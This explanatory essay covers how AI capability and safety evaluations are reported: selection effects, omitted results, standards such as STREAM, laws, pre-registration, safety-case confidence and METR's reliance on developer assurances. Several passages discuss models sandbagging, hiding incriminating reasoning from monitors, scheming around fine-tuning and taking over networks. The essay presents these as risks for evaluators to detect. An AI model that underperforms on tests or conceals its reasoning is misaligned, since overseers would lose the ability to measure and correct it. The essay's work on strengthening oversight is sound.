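Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, and each would answer 80% of a large pool of questions correctly. The developer tests each version on a separate random sample of 100 questions from the pool, so each score has a standard error of 4 points. By chance, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate. A developer who publishes only that score would typically report about 86%.

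The table shows how the excess grows with the number of versions, assuming that the scores are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess in this example | Chance that the best score's 95% interval lies entirely above the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3 points | 7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6 points | 22% |
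| 27 | 2.0 | 8 points | 50% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 9 points | 72% |

A confidence interval beside the best score doesn't solve the problem, because the usual formula doesn't adjust for the developer having picked the highest score. A longer test helps more, since with 10,000 questions the best of ten scores would be only about 0.6 points too high. The excess is also smaller if all the versions answer the same questions, since an easy set of questions raises all their scores together. If the errors in the versions' scores have a correlation of *r*, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

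In practice, some versions are better than others, so choosing the one with the highest score is a sensible way to pick a product. If the versions' true success rates vary as much as their scores vary by luck, about half of the winner's lead over the average version is real. The developer can remove the other half by retesting the winner on new questions and publishing only the second score.

The same effect can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose the model in the running example takes over the network in 5% of attempts, and an evaluator runs ten series of 60 attempts with ten equally good prompts. There is a 38% chance that at least one series contains no takeovers. Publishing that series alone would appear to show that the takeover rate is below 5%, although the 600 attempts would contain about 30 takeovers.

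### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this kind involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors enter a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site then turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests, and a model 17 points ahead should win about 52%.

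*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million contests and 243 models. It found that several large developers had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site without having to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten between January and March. The paper found no private versions from academic labs.

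Singh and colleagues measured the effect of luck by entering the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising. But a developer that could discard the lower score would have gained several places without improving its model. The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

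LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It also disputed the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena pointed out that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

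LMArena's figure is more plausible for gains due to luck alone. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest score among 50 identical models would be about 14 points too high on average. A gain of 100 points would require versions that differed greatly in how much voters liked them, and most of that gain would reflect real preferences.

The software developer Simon Willison argued that LMArena's first response missed the main point. If companies can enter dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best, they benefit from gaming the site, and readers can't see how good the other models were. That objection holds even if the practice inflates scores by only 11 points.

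Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. LMArena instead planned to mark a released model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if more than ten models had been in private testing in parallel. New votes are a good way to correct for a lucky score, but a developer that tested ten versions would get no label. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs the leaderboard.

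### Other choices that readers don't see

A developer can also publish a score for a version that users never get. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena in April 2025, but users found it less impressive than its rank suggested. The news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* cites TechCrunch's explanation that Meta may have entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". Safety tests have a similar problem if the developer continues training a model after an evaluator tests it. The later version may have abilities that the tested one lacked, as AISI found with two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview.

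Omitting whole tests can be just as misleading. If two equally good models take 12 tests, each will probably lead on about six. A developer that publishes only the six its model won will appear to have the better model in every field. Readers can spot this by comparing the tests in a new model report with those in the developer's previous one. The new model may have done badly on a missing test, or the developer may have dropped the test because every recent model gets nearly everything right.

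Sometimes a report includes a test result but omits a known caveat about the test. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gives an example from Anthropic. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that a set of biology tests was no longer hard enough to rule out dangerous abilities. In its Claude 4 report, it said that the models were below the threshold on those tests but didn't repeat the warning.

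A company can report results selectively without intending to mislead. The essay *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how pressure before a launch can lead to this. A team plans ten runs, technical faults spoil three, and the company reports an average over five because nobody wants to delay the release. That average depends on which five of the seven valid runs the team used. If it used the best five, the average would be too high by about 0.4 times the standard deviation of single runs.

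In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn about reports that give results only for models with their safeguards on. For example, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. If OpenAI had published only that score, gpt-oss would have looked harmless on the test.

Selective comparisons can also make a model look better than it is. McCaslin and colleagues note that some companies have compared their models with outdated scores from competitors. In a safety report, leaving out a comparison may be the more serious problem. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) write that Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. They added scores from human experts.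 Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and may have matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the test.

The format of a test can also hide progress. When OpenAI gave its o1 and o3 models SecureBio's virology test, it asked them to choose a single answer to each question. Both scored 59%, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no improvement. SecureBio recommends a harder format in which a model has to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, so the choice of format isn't evidence that OpenAI meant to hide the improvement.

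### Results without a reason

In June 2025, Stein-Perlman complained mainly that companies published test results and a reassuring conclusion without explaining how the results supported the conclusion. OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would cross its "High" threshold. o3 did well on one of the four biology tests in its report and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put o3 below the threshold, or what results would have put it above.

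Stein-Perlman found similar gaps elsewhere. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently help people through the hardest stages of making a weapon, but didn't say what score would have changed that conclusion. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons, but mostly didn't say which tests it based this on. OpenAI said that its models could not solve enough professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and the company didn't say how many would be enough.

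The number of attempts a company counts can greatly change the result. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, based on a single attempt by the model. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. Both scores are correct, but the higher one is more relevant if a user can try several times and keep the best answer.

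One commenter on the critique defended the companies' high thresholds by arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or continued learning, so a model might match experts on them and still be of little use to someone building a weapon. This argument is reasonable, but a company that relies on it should include it in the report and name a result that would count as evidence of danger.

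The critique applies whenever a developer claims that a model lacks a capability or is below a threshold. Developers now sometimes avoid such claims by saying only that they can't rule the capability out, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A developer that adds safeguards on that basis doesn't have to show that the model is incapable, but it does have to show that the safeguards work. OpenAI's system card for Astra also acknowledged that covert sandbagging is hard to catch, which weakens its evidence.

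### What is usually missing

Stein-Perlman chose examples from four companies. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected nearly 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked how much information came with the results.

One analysis checked whether reported results included the minimum details needed to rerun a test. For ordinary benchmarks, these were the model's temperature setting and maximum output length. Tests of agents also required the evaluation plan and the limits on each run. At least one of these details was missing from 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The plan and limits were missing from every agent result. Without knowing the token budget for a run, a reader can't tell how much an agent's failure proves.

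Developers documented their results less well than outsiders did. In the 180 cases where both reported the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic details and developers supplied none. The benchmarks were also poorly documented. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information Reuel and colleagues looked for, such as what it measures and its known limitations.

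Readers can rarely check one report against another. In one study's collection of scores, only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Different organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of those differences could be due to chance, since the threshold ignores sampling error. The collection also relies heavily on leaderboards and automatic conversion, so some details recorded as missing may exist in documents that the software didn't read. Even so, readers can't easily judge a score if they have to search elsewhere for the settings.

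### Deciding what would count as danger

STREAM, the standard McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, lists what a model report should include about chemical and biological benchmarks. They developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and scored, elicitation, the model's results, the comparison with people, and the interpretation. Three of the criteria directly affect how confident a reader should be.

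The first asks which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. In the network example, the evaluator could say in advance that a single takeover would show that the model can do it, and that 60 failures in 60 attempts would rule out a success rate of 5% or more on that network. One takeover in 60 would then establish the capability without ruling out a rate of 5% or more. Without such a rule, an evaluator can decide after seeing the results that they aren't high enough to be worrying.

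Another criterion asks for measures of uncertainty and the number of runs, so that readers don't mistake repeated runs for extra questions.

The third covers what would falsify the overall conclusion and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. A developer might say it would withdraw its claim if an outside team got the model to take over the network with a different scaffold. This gives critics a way to prove the developer wrong and commits the developer to accepting the result. STREAM also covers how long the developer had to interpret the results before release, and whether people involved disagreed about what they meant.

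Reed and colleagues checked three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people judged most of the tests independently, the group settled disagreements, and the companies' safety teams could respond. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what would falsify the conclusion.

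For any one test, the best reports met or partly met only about half of the applicable criteria. But the companies left out different things. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals on the virology test but no human scores, and the other two did the reverse. Each could therefore improve its report by adding something a competitor already publishes.

These findings support Stein-Perlman's complaint that the companies didn't say what would change their minds. The findings come from three of the more detailed reports of the time, all written before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues include people who helped write the standard. STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test can meet every criterion. Its criteria cover the exact version tested, but none directly covers how many other versions the developer tested without publishing the results.

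### Guidance for evaluators

Three sets of guidance published or in use in 2026 cover different parts of the problem.

NIST released a draft of *AI 800-2*, its guidance on automated benchmarks, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance that the international network of government AI institutes issued in July still linked to the draft.

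The network's document is for outside evaluators and concentrates on running automated tests. NAAIMES advises them to keep full transcripts, record the exact model version and settings, label debugging runs separately from final ones, report uncertainty, and say whether safeguards were on. Selective reporting would then be much easier to detect, because the records would show the runs an evaluator left out. But the document doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't help a reader decide whether a score supports a claim of safety. It also leaves most agent-specific issues to other guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network will give agents particular attention next.

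AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is about the evaluator's relationship with the developer. SecureBio, which helped write it, says it covers access to the model, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods, and the protection of sensitive information.

| Guidance | Written for | Main subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Technical staff at any organisation that tests AI | Choosing, running and reporting benchmarks | Public draft, January 2026 |
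| NAAIMES guidance | Outside evaluators | Running automated tests and keeping records | Published July 2026 |
| AEF-1 | Independent evaluators | Access, independence and disclosure | In use at SecureBio |

An evaluator could follow all three at once. NIST and the network help with measurement, and AEF-1 helps keep a developer from influencing what the evaluator publishes.

### What the law requires

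The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, developers send the EU's AI Office a model report. In it, they must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, which is similar to STREAM's request for falsification conditions. They must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so they can't show only convenient ones.

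As NAAIMES notes, the chapter also requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result doesn't come from a flaw in the test), external validity (the result applies outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can obtain the result again). The public sees less than the AI Office does, because developers have to publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

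California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish more but is less specific about methods. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify what they removed as far as those concerns allow.

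SB 53 doesn't require developers to report error bars, the number of runs or which versions they tested. A developer could probably summarise its results as the law requires without mentioning unfavourable runs, although a serious omission might count as misleading.

### Registering the plan in advance

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences often pre-register a study, recording what they will test and how they will analyse the results before collecting data. NAAIMES considers this best practice for AI evaluations too. It suggests agreeing on the experiments, and even on a draft of the results report, before the evaluator starts setting up the model.

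Registration makes omissions visible. If the plan lists ten versions and the final report gives one score, readers can ask what happened to the other nine. Registration also stops an evaluator from lowering the standard for success after seeing the results. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, applies registration to the whole evaluation, so that readers can see whether the analysis led the evaluators to change their goals.

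Elicitation can't follow a fixed plan, because evaluators have to try things and respond to what they find. They can instead register a plan for only the final test, stating the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the result that would support each conclusion. They would still report how many prompts and scaffolds they tried beforehand. Evaluators can change the registered plan if they date and explain the changes.

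Secrecy before a launch is another obstacle, since a public plan could reveal an unreleased model. A developer could lodge the plan with an outside institute or publish a digital fingerprint of the file. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the plan, but can be used later to prove that nobody has altered it. Neither method stops a developer from running the test privately and registering a plan after seeing the result. This is much harder if an outside evaluator keeps some questions secret until the final test.

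Pre-registration seems to be rare. In the collection Reuel and colleagues assembled, the field for a link to a registered plan was empty for every benchmark. That may be partly because the field is new, but none of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues examined gave clear falsification conditions, registered or not.

### Who controls the report?

A developer that tests its own model decides both what to run and what to publish. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that there are many questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*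 (2026) points to a related concern, that an evaluator may be given access and still not be able to tell the public much.

SecureBio's rules show what independence requires in practice. It may accept money to cover a test's cost, but never on terms that depend on the result, and it discloses the funding. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. It states which versions of the model it tested and for how long, so readers can tell whether it had enough access.

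SecureBio says it will publish its own reports "when necessary and helpful" for transparency and integrity. If no report appears, outsiders can't tell whether the results were dull, too dangerous to share or awkward for the developer. Evaluators could fix this by publicly listing every assessment they complete, including those they don't publish. The list would also show whether an evaluator that depends on companies for access tends to publish only favorable results.

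### Details too dangerous to publish

Some omissions are justified. A test of knowledge about biological weapons may contain instructions for making them, and a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same. Publishing test questions can also lead to contamination. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI safety institute, favors openness by default but recommends withholding these three kinds of material from the public.

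It suggests different levels of detail for different readers. The public would get the purpose, method, limits and uncertainty of a test, with a general description of the questions. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more of the sensitive material, and the developer might need everything to fix the problem. STREAM adds a way for the public to rely on details it can't see. The developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the model report includes a statement from that body.

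AISI says it is an open question what evaluators should share, because publishing a method can help others reproduce a dangerous capability. Even a bare result could draw attention to a model that is unusually good at a dangerous task. But most of what model reports leave out carries little of this risk. An attacker learns almost nothing from the number of runs, the margin of error, the number of versions tested or the score that would have triggered safeguards, so safety is not a good reason to withhold these details.

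### A disclosure note for the 60 failures

The evaluator in the running example could add a short note to its graded statement about the network. The details here are illustrative:

> We registered our plan with an outside institute before the final test. The plan was to make 60 attempts with version 1.3 of the model and claim a success rate below 1 in 20 only if all of them failed. We made 60 attempts and excluded none. While choosing the prompt and tools, we made another 45 attempts on the same network, using six other prompts. These also failed, but we don't count them in the 60. The model's content filters were off. The developer paid our computing costs and read this report before publication, but could not change our findings. We have withheld the list of flaws in the network. The institute has seen it and agrees that the omission doesn't affect our conclusions. The developer tested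 two earlier versions on a similar network and has not shared the results with us.

The last sentence could matter more than the 60 failures. If either earlier version had taken over that network, the evaluator would have good reason to suspect poor elicitation or sandbagging in version 1.3, so it should lower its confidence until it has seen the results.

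## How do separate doubts add up to one level of confidence?

In the running example, the evaluator recorded 60 failures, which might be misleading for several reasons, such as weak elicitation or sandbagging. The developer wants to know how confident to be that the model rarely takes over networks like this one, so the evaluator has to combine these doubts.

### Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm

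A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. In the simplest kind for an AI model, the developer argues that the model is safe to release because it can't cause the harm in question. If the model could cause that harm, the developer has to argue either that the developer's controls will prevent it or that the model is trustworthy.

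In 2024, Goemans and colleagues published a template for an inability argument about hacking. Its main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This rests on the claims that the model wouldn't help attackers with known kinds of attack, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds. Those claims rest on narrower ones, down to ones that test results can support directly, such as that the model did no better than an apprentice on a set of hacking tasks.

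*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) used this template to study how much confidence such an argument can justify. It followed Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby. The assessor first checks that the narrower claims would guarantee the broader one if they were all true. The assessor then looks for "defeaters", reasons to doubt any part of the argument, and decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The assessor assigns probabilities last. One serious unresolved defeater leaves the main claim unsupported, however high the other probabilities are.

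Defeaters can weaken an argument in different ways. In the running example, a takeover by an almost identical model would be evidence against the claim itself. An expired password would make the 60 failures worthless as evidence. If the network was unusually secure, the failures could be real and still show little about other networks.

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that other people in the company, and then people outside it, look for flaws. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

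### Seven small doubts

Barrett and colleagues then calculated the confidence in one small part of the hacking argument, using hypothetical details. This part is about new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance, so the argument relies on the developer noticing such an attack and taking the model offline within seven days. Although this part belongs to an inability argument, it depends on how quickly people respond rather than on what the model can do.

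The seven-day claim has seven components. Three are claims about timing: monitoring will detect the attack within one day, the developer will revise its safety case within five more days, and it will take the model offline within another day. Three are side-claims about the evidence for each timing claim, for example that a test of the shutdown procedure was realistic. The seventh is that the three steps follow one another without delay.

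Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine the probabilities. The product method multiplies them, which is correct if the components are independent:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₇

The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances that each component is wrong and subtracts the total from 1:

*P* ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*₇)]

This gives a minimum, which holds however the components are related. To reach 95% overall with seven equal probabilities, the two methods require

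*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.9927

1 − 7(1 − *p*) = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.9929

Each component therefore needs a probability of about 99.3%. As a check, 0.993⁷ is about 0.952, and seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%, which leaves 95.1%.

Barrett and colleagues think that 99.3% would be extremely hard to achieve, especially for predictions about people, such as whether executives would accept the cost of a shutdown. When they tried invented probabilities between 60% and 90%, multiplying them gave only 17%. Adding the doubts instead gave a total above 100%, so the minimum confidence by that method was zero. A complete safety case would be harder still, because with 50 components, each would need about 99.9%.

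Making a weaker claim can ease the problem. Barrett and colleagues suggest replacing "no unacceptable risk" with a statement that losses above a certain amount have at most a certain probability. The running example's limit of 1 in 20 attempts is a weaker claim of this kind.

### Combining the doubts about the 60 failures

The evaluator makes the broader claim that the 1-in-20 limit would also hold on similar networks, for a skilled user who spent a month improving the prompts and tools. The argument works only if five things are true. The probabilities here are invented, though the first is close to the result of the statistical calculation if we assume beforehand that every success rate is equally likely.

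| What has to be true | Probability | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 failures weren't just luck | 95% | 5% |
| The elicitation was adequate | 85% | 15% |
| The model wasn't sandbagging | 95% | 5% |
| The set-up had no fault | 97% | 3% |
| The network was representative | 80% | 20% |

The product is

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.80 ≈ 0.60

The doubts add up to 48%, which leaves at least 52% confidence. On the US intelligence scale, 60% counts as "likely", but 52% is only a "roughly even chance". The evaluator's narrower claim, about this network under the tested conditions, doesn't require the network to be representative or the elicitation to be good enough for a month-long effort. It therefore depends only on the other three probabilities, which multiply to 88%, or "very likely".

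Evaluators can also use the calculation to decide what to test next. Even unlimited further attempts on the same network would remove only the doubt about luck, raising the product from 60% to 63%. Tests on several other networks would raise it to 71% if they increased the last probability from 80% to 95%. Barrett and colleagues recommend ranking doubts in a similar way, by how likely each is to prove justified, how much resolving it would raise confidence, and how much work that would take.

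But this method gives a lower result when an evaluator considers more doubts. An evaluator who never considered whether the network was representative would report a higher confidence, 74%, despite being less thorough. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise the result for a more careful argument, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective.

### If the argument fails, the claim may still be true

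The 60% is the probability that every step of the argument holds. The other 40% is the probability that at least one step fails, which is different from the probability that the model exceeds the limit. If the elicitation was poor, the evaluator loses a reason to believe the claim, but a better prompt might also have failed to get the model past the limit. Barrett and colleagues likewise define confidence as how well the argument supports the claim. Zero confidence means that the argument provides no support, though the claim could still be true.

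To get the probability of the claim itself, the evaluator also has to estimate how likely it is to be true if the argument fails. If that is 50%, the total is

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80

The evaluator could therefore report a probability of at least 60%, with 80% as a best estimate. The best estimate assumes a 50% chance that the model lacks the ability even if a step in the argument fails. That 50% is also a judgement, and it should depend on which step is most likely to fail. Evidence of sandbagging should lower it more than an expired password would, because a model can only hide an ability it has to some degree.

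### When doubts share a cause

The product method assumes that if one doubt is justified, the others are no more likely to be justified. But a rushed evaluator is more likely both to make a set-up mistake and to stop elicitation too early. Barrett and colleagues note the same problem in their example, where the same team and budget might cover both monitoring and shutdown.

If the doubts tend to be justified together, the argument fails less often, so the product is too low. However the five doubts are related, the chance that all the steps hold is between 52% and 80%. It is 80% if the smaller doubts are justified only when the largest one is, and 52% if no two can be justified at once. The sum of the doubts is exact only when no two can be justified at once. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that it is exact when the doubts are independent.

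Shared causes have the opposite effect on separate lines of evidence for the same claim. New evidence raises confidence most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose the evaluator gives the claim an 80% probability and asks an outside team to attack several similar networks. The team would fail 95% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false, so a failure would raise the probability to 93%. But if the team reuses the evaluator's prompts, tools and network, it might fail 85% of the time even if the claim is false, and a failure would raise the probability only to 82%.

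Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines evidence in words. It claims that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and supports this with four narrower claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". A conclusion can be stronger than any of its supports only if they rest on at least partly different evidence. This conclusion is about propensity, but the same reasoning would apply to capability. The argument also includes a claim about inability, that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report's arguments about automated research and about chemical and biological weapons are less formal.

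### Where the probabilities come from

Someone has to estimate probabilities for the claims at the bottom of the argument. Barrett and colleagues had no panel of human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, saw a summary of the others' answers and estimated again. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 points. It imitates the Delphi method, in which human experts revise their forecasts in rounds.

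The panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. It was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, who often had more recent information. That is encouraging, but the panel's forecasts were also less extreme than the human ones, and well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If half the events happen, a forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events will happen.

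The panel then assigned probabilities to eight doubts about the hacking argument. Seven were between 62% and 73%, including the doubts that combined test scores miss real capabilities (68%) and that developers have reasons not to shut a model down (67%). The panel gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to resolve most of these doubts before relying on the argument.

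The results changed little when they ran the panel ten times, and they consider this consistency an advantage over human judgement. But copies of one model share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right. A newer model would probably forecast better, but 50 copies of it still wouldn't give independent forecasts.

Safety engineers are sceptical of such calculations. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, in which 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and only one a positive view. A 2017 review by Graydon and Holloway found that some of the methods gave implausible results and that their supporters rarely tested them. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that the final number means little on its own and is best used for comparisons, and Barrett and colleagues agree.

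In the running example, lowering each of the five probabilities by five points would reduce the product from 60% to 45%, and few people could confidently argue against those lower values. An evaluator should therefore publish the inputs with the result and give the result as a range.

### What METR had to take on trust

METR's reports on two OpenAI models, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, also rest on a chain of claims. METR combined a benchmark trend, a review of the models' written reasoning and a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, without multiplying probabilities.

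For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR first checked that the model's time horizon fitted the existing trend. It then simulated many possible rates of progress, assumed that OpenAI might have similar models 60 days before release, and took a time horizon that only 2.5% of the simulations exceeded. To conclude from this that the risk was low, METR relied on its experience that agents do worse in real settings than on benchmarks. For example, earlier agents could solve hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore thought it unlikely that, within six months, OpenAI's models would speed up AI research tenfold or survive on their own while people tried to shut them down.

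METR checked for sandbagging by reviewing the reasoning in 81 transcripts, using an automated monitor on 51 and reading the other 30 itself. The monitor flagged seven transcripts, and METR's staff judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it could miss some cases even when the reasoning was visible.

METR had introduced the checklist for GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers increased its confidence that the test scores and the monitoring results weren't misleading. The assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max supported five parts of the argument:

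| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training hadn't made the results misleading | Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and no training directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model wasn't much better at sandbagging than earlier ones | Its capabilities fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor |
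| The results matched what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that contradicted them, and had shared any methods known to improve performance drastically |
| The model couldn't easily sabotage safety work at OpenAI | OpenAI didn't rely on it for critical safety work, and some human oversight covered its security-critical work |
| Time horizons would stay below 20 hours for six months | Confidential information |

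METR took these unverified statements as true. It measured the time horizon with its own tests, so that result doesn't depend on them. But the conclusions that the model didn't have much greater hidden ability and that the next six months carried little risk do. For example, if OpenAI had trained the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, 81 clean transcripts would be very weak evidence.

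If each of the five groups of assurances had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would be true 77% of the time. But they came from the same company, so one false answer would cast doubt on the other four. The chance that all five are true is therefore higher than 77%, but they are also more likely to fail together than if they were independent.

OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve the report. METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

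METR's September 2026 assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 still relied heavily on the developer. METR drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview, and on its own knowledge of trends and earlier models. It supplemented this with a few of its own tests (METR, 2026).

### Should evaluators publish the evidence?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that developers' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, so trying to verify them is premature. Cotra was writing in a personal capacity about the risk of humanity losing control of AI, but the same problem affects capability claims. Nobody can say how likely it is that a model poses no "unacceptable" cyber risk until the developer defines "unacceptable".

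Cotra wants evaluators to investigate specific questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Developers could learn which safety methods work for their competitors. Outside scientists, who gain less from fast progress than company employees do, could help set standards. Publication would also show which evaluators do good work and make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient one. Cotra accepts that companies will need to redact some information and that evaluators have limited time. For example, METR published the methods of one of its investigations, but not the prompts or code.

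The best reply is that some of the most useful evidence can't be public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that details of its safety work could help malicious actors and that information about computing and training is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has therefore begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, so that METR can publish reasoned conclusions and whatever evidence it can share. An evaluator that used only publishable evidence might never learn how a model was trained, which was the subject of OpenAI's assurances. Evaluators also have secrets, such as test questions, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect these poorly.

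METR's first results with this kind of access support both sides. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version of its report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version its central estimate was just below 2 and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. Without private access, METR couldn't have told readers how close the estimate was to 2.

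Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

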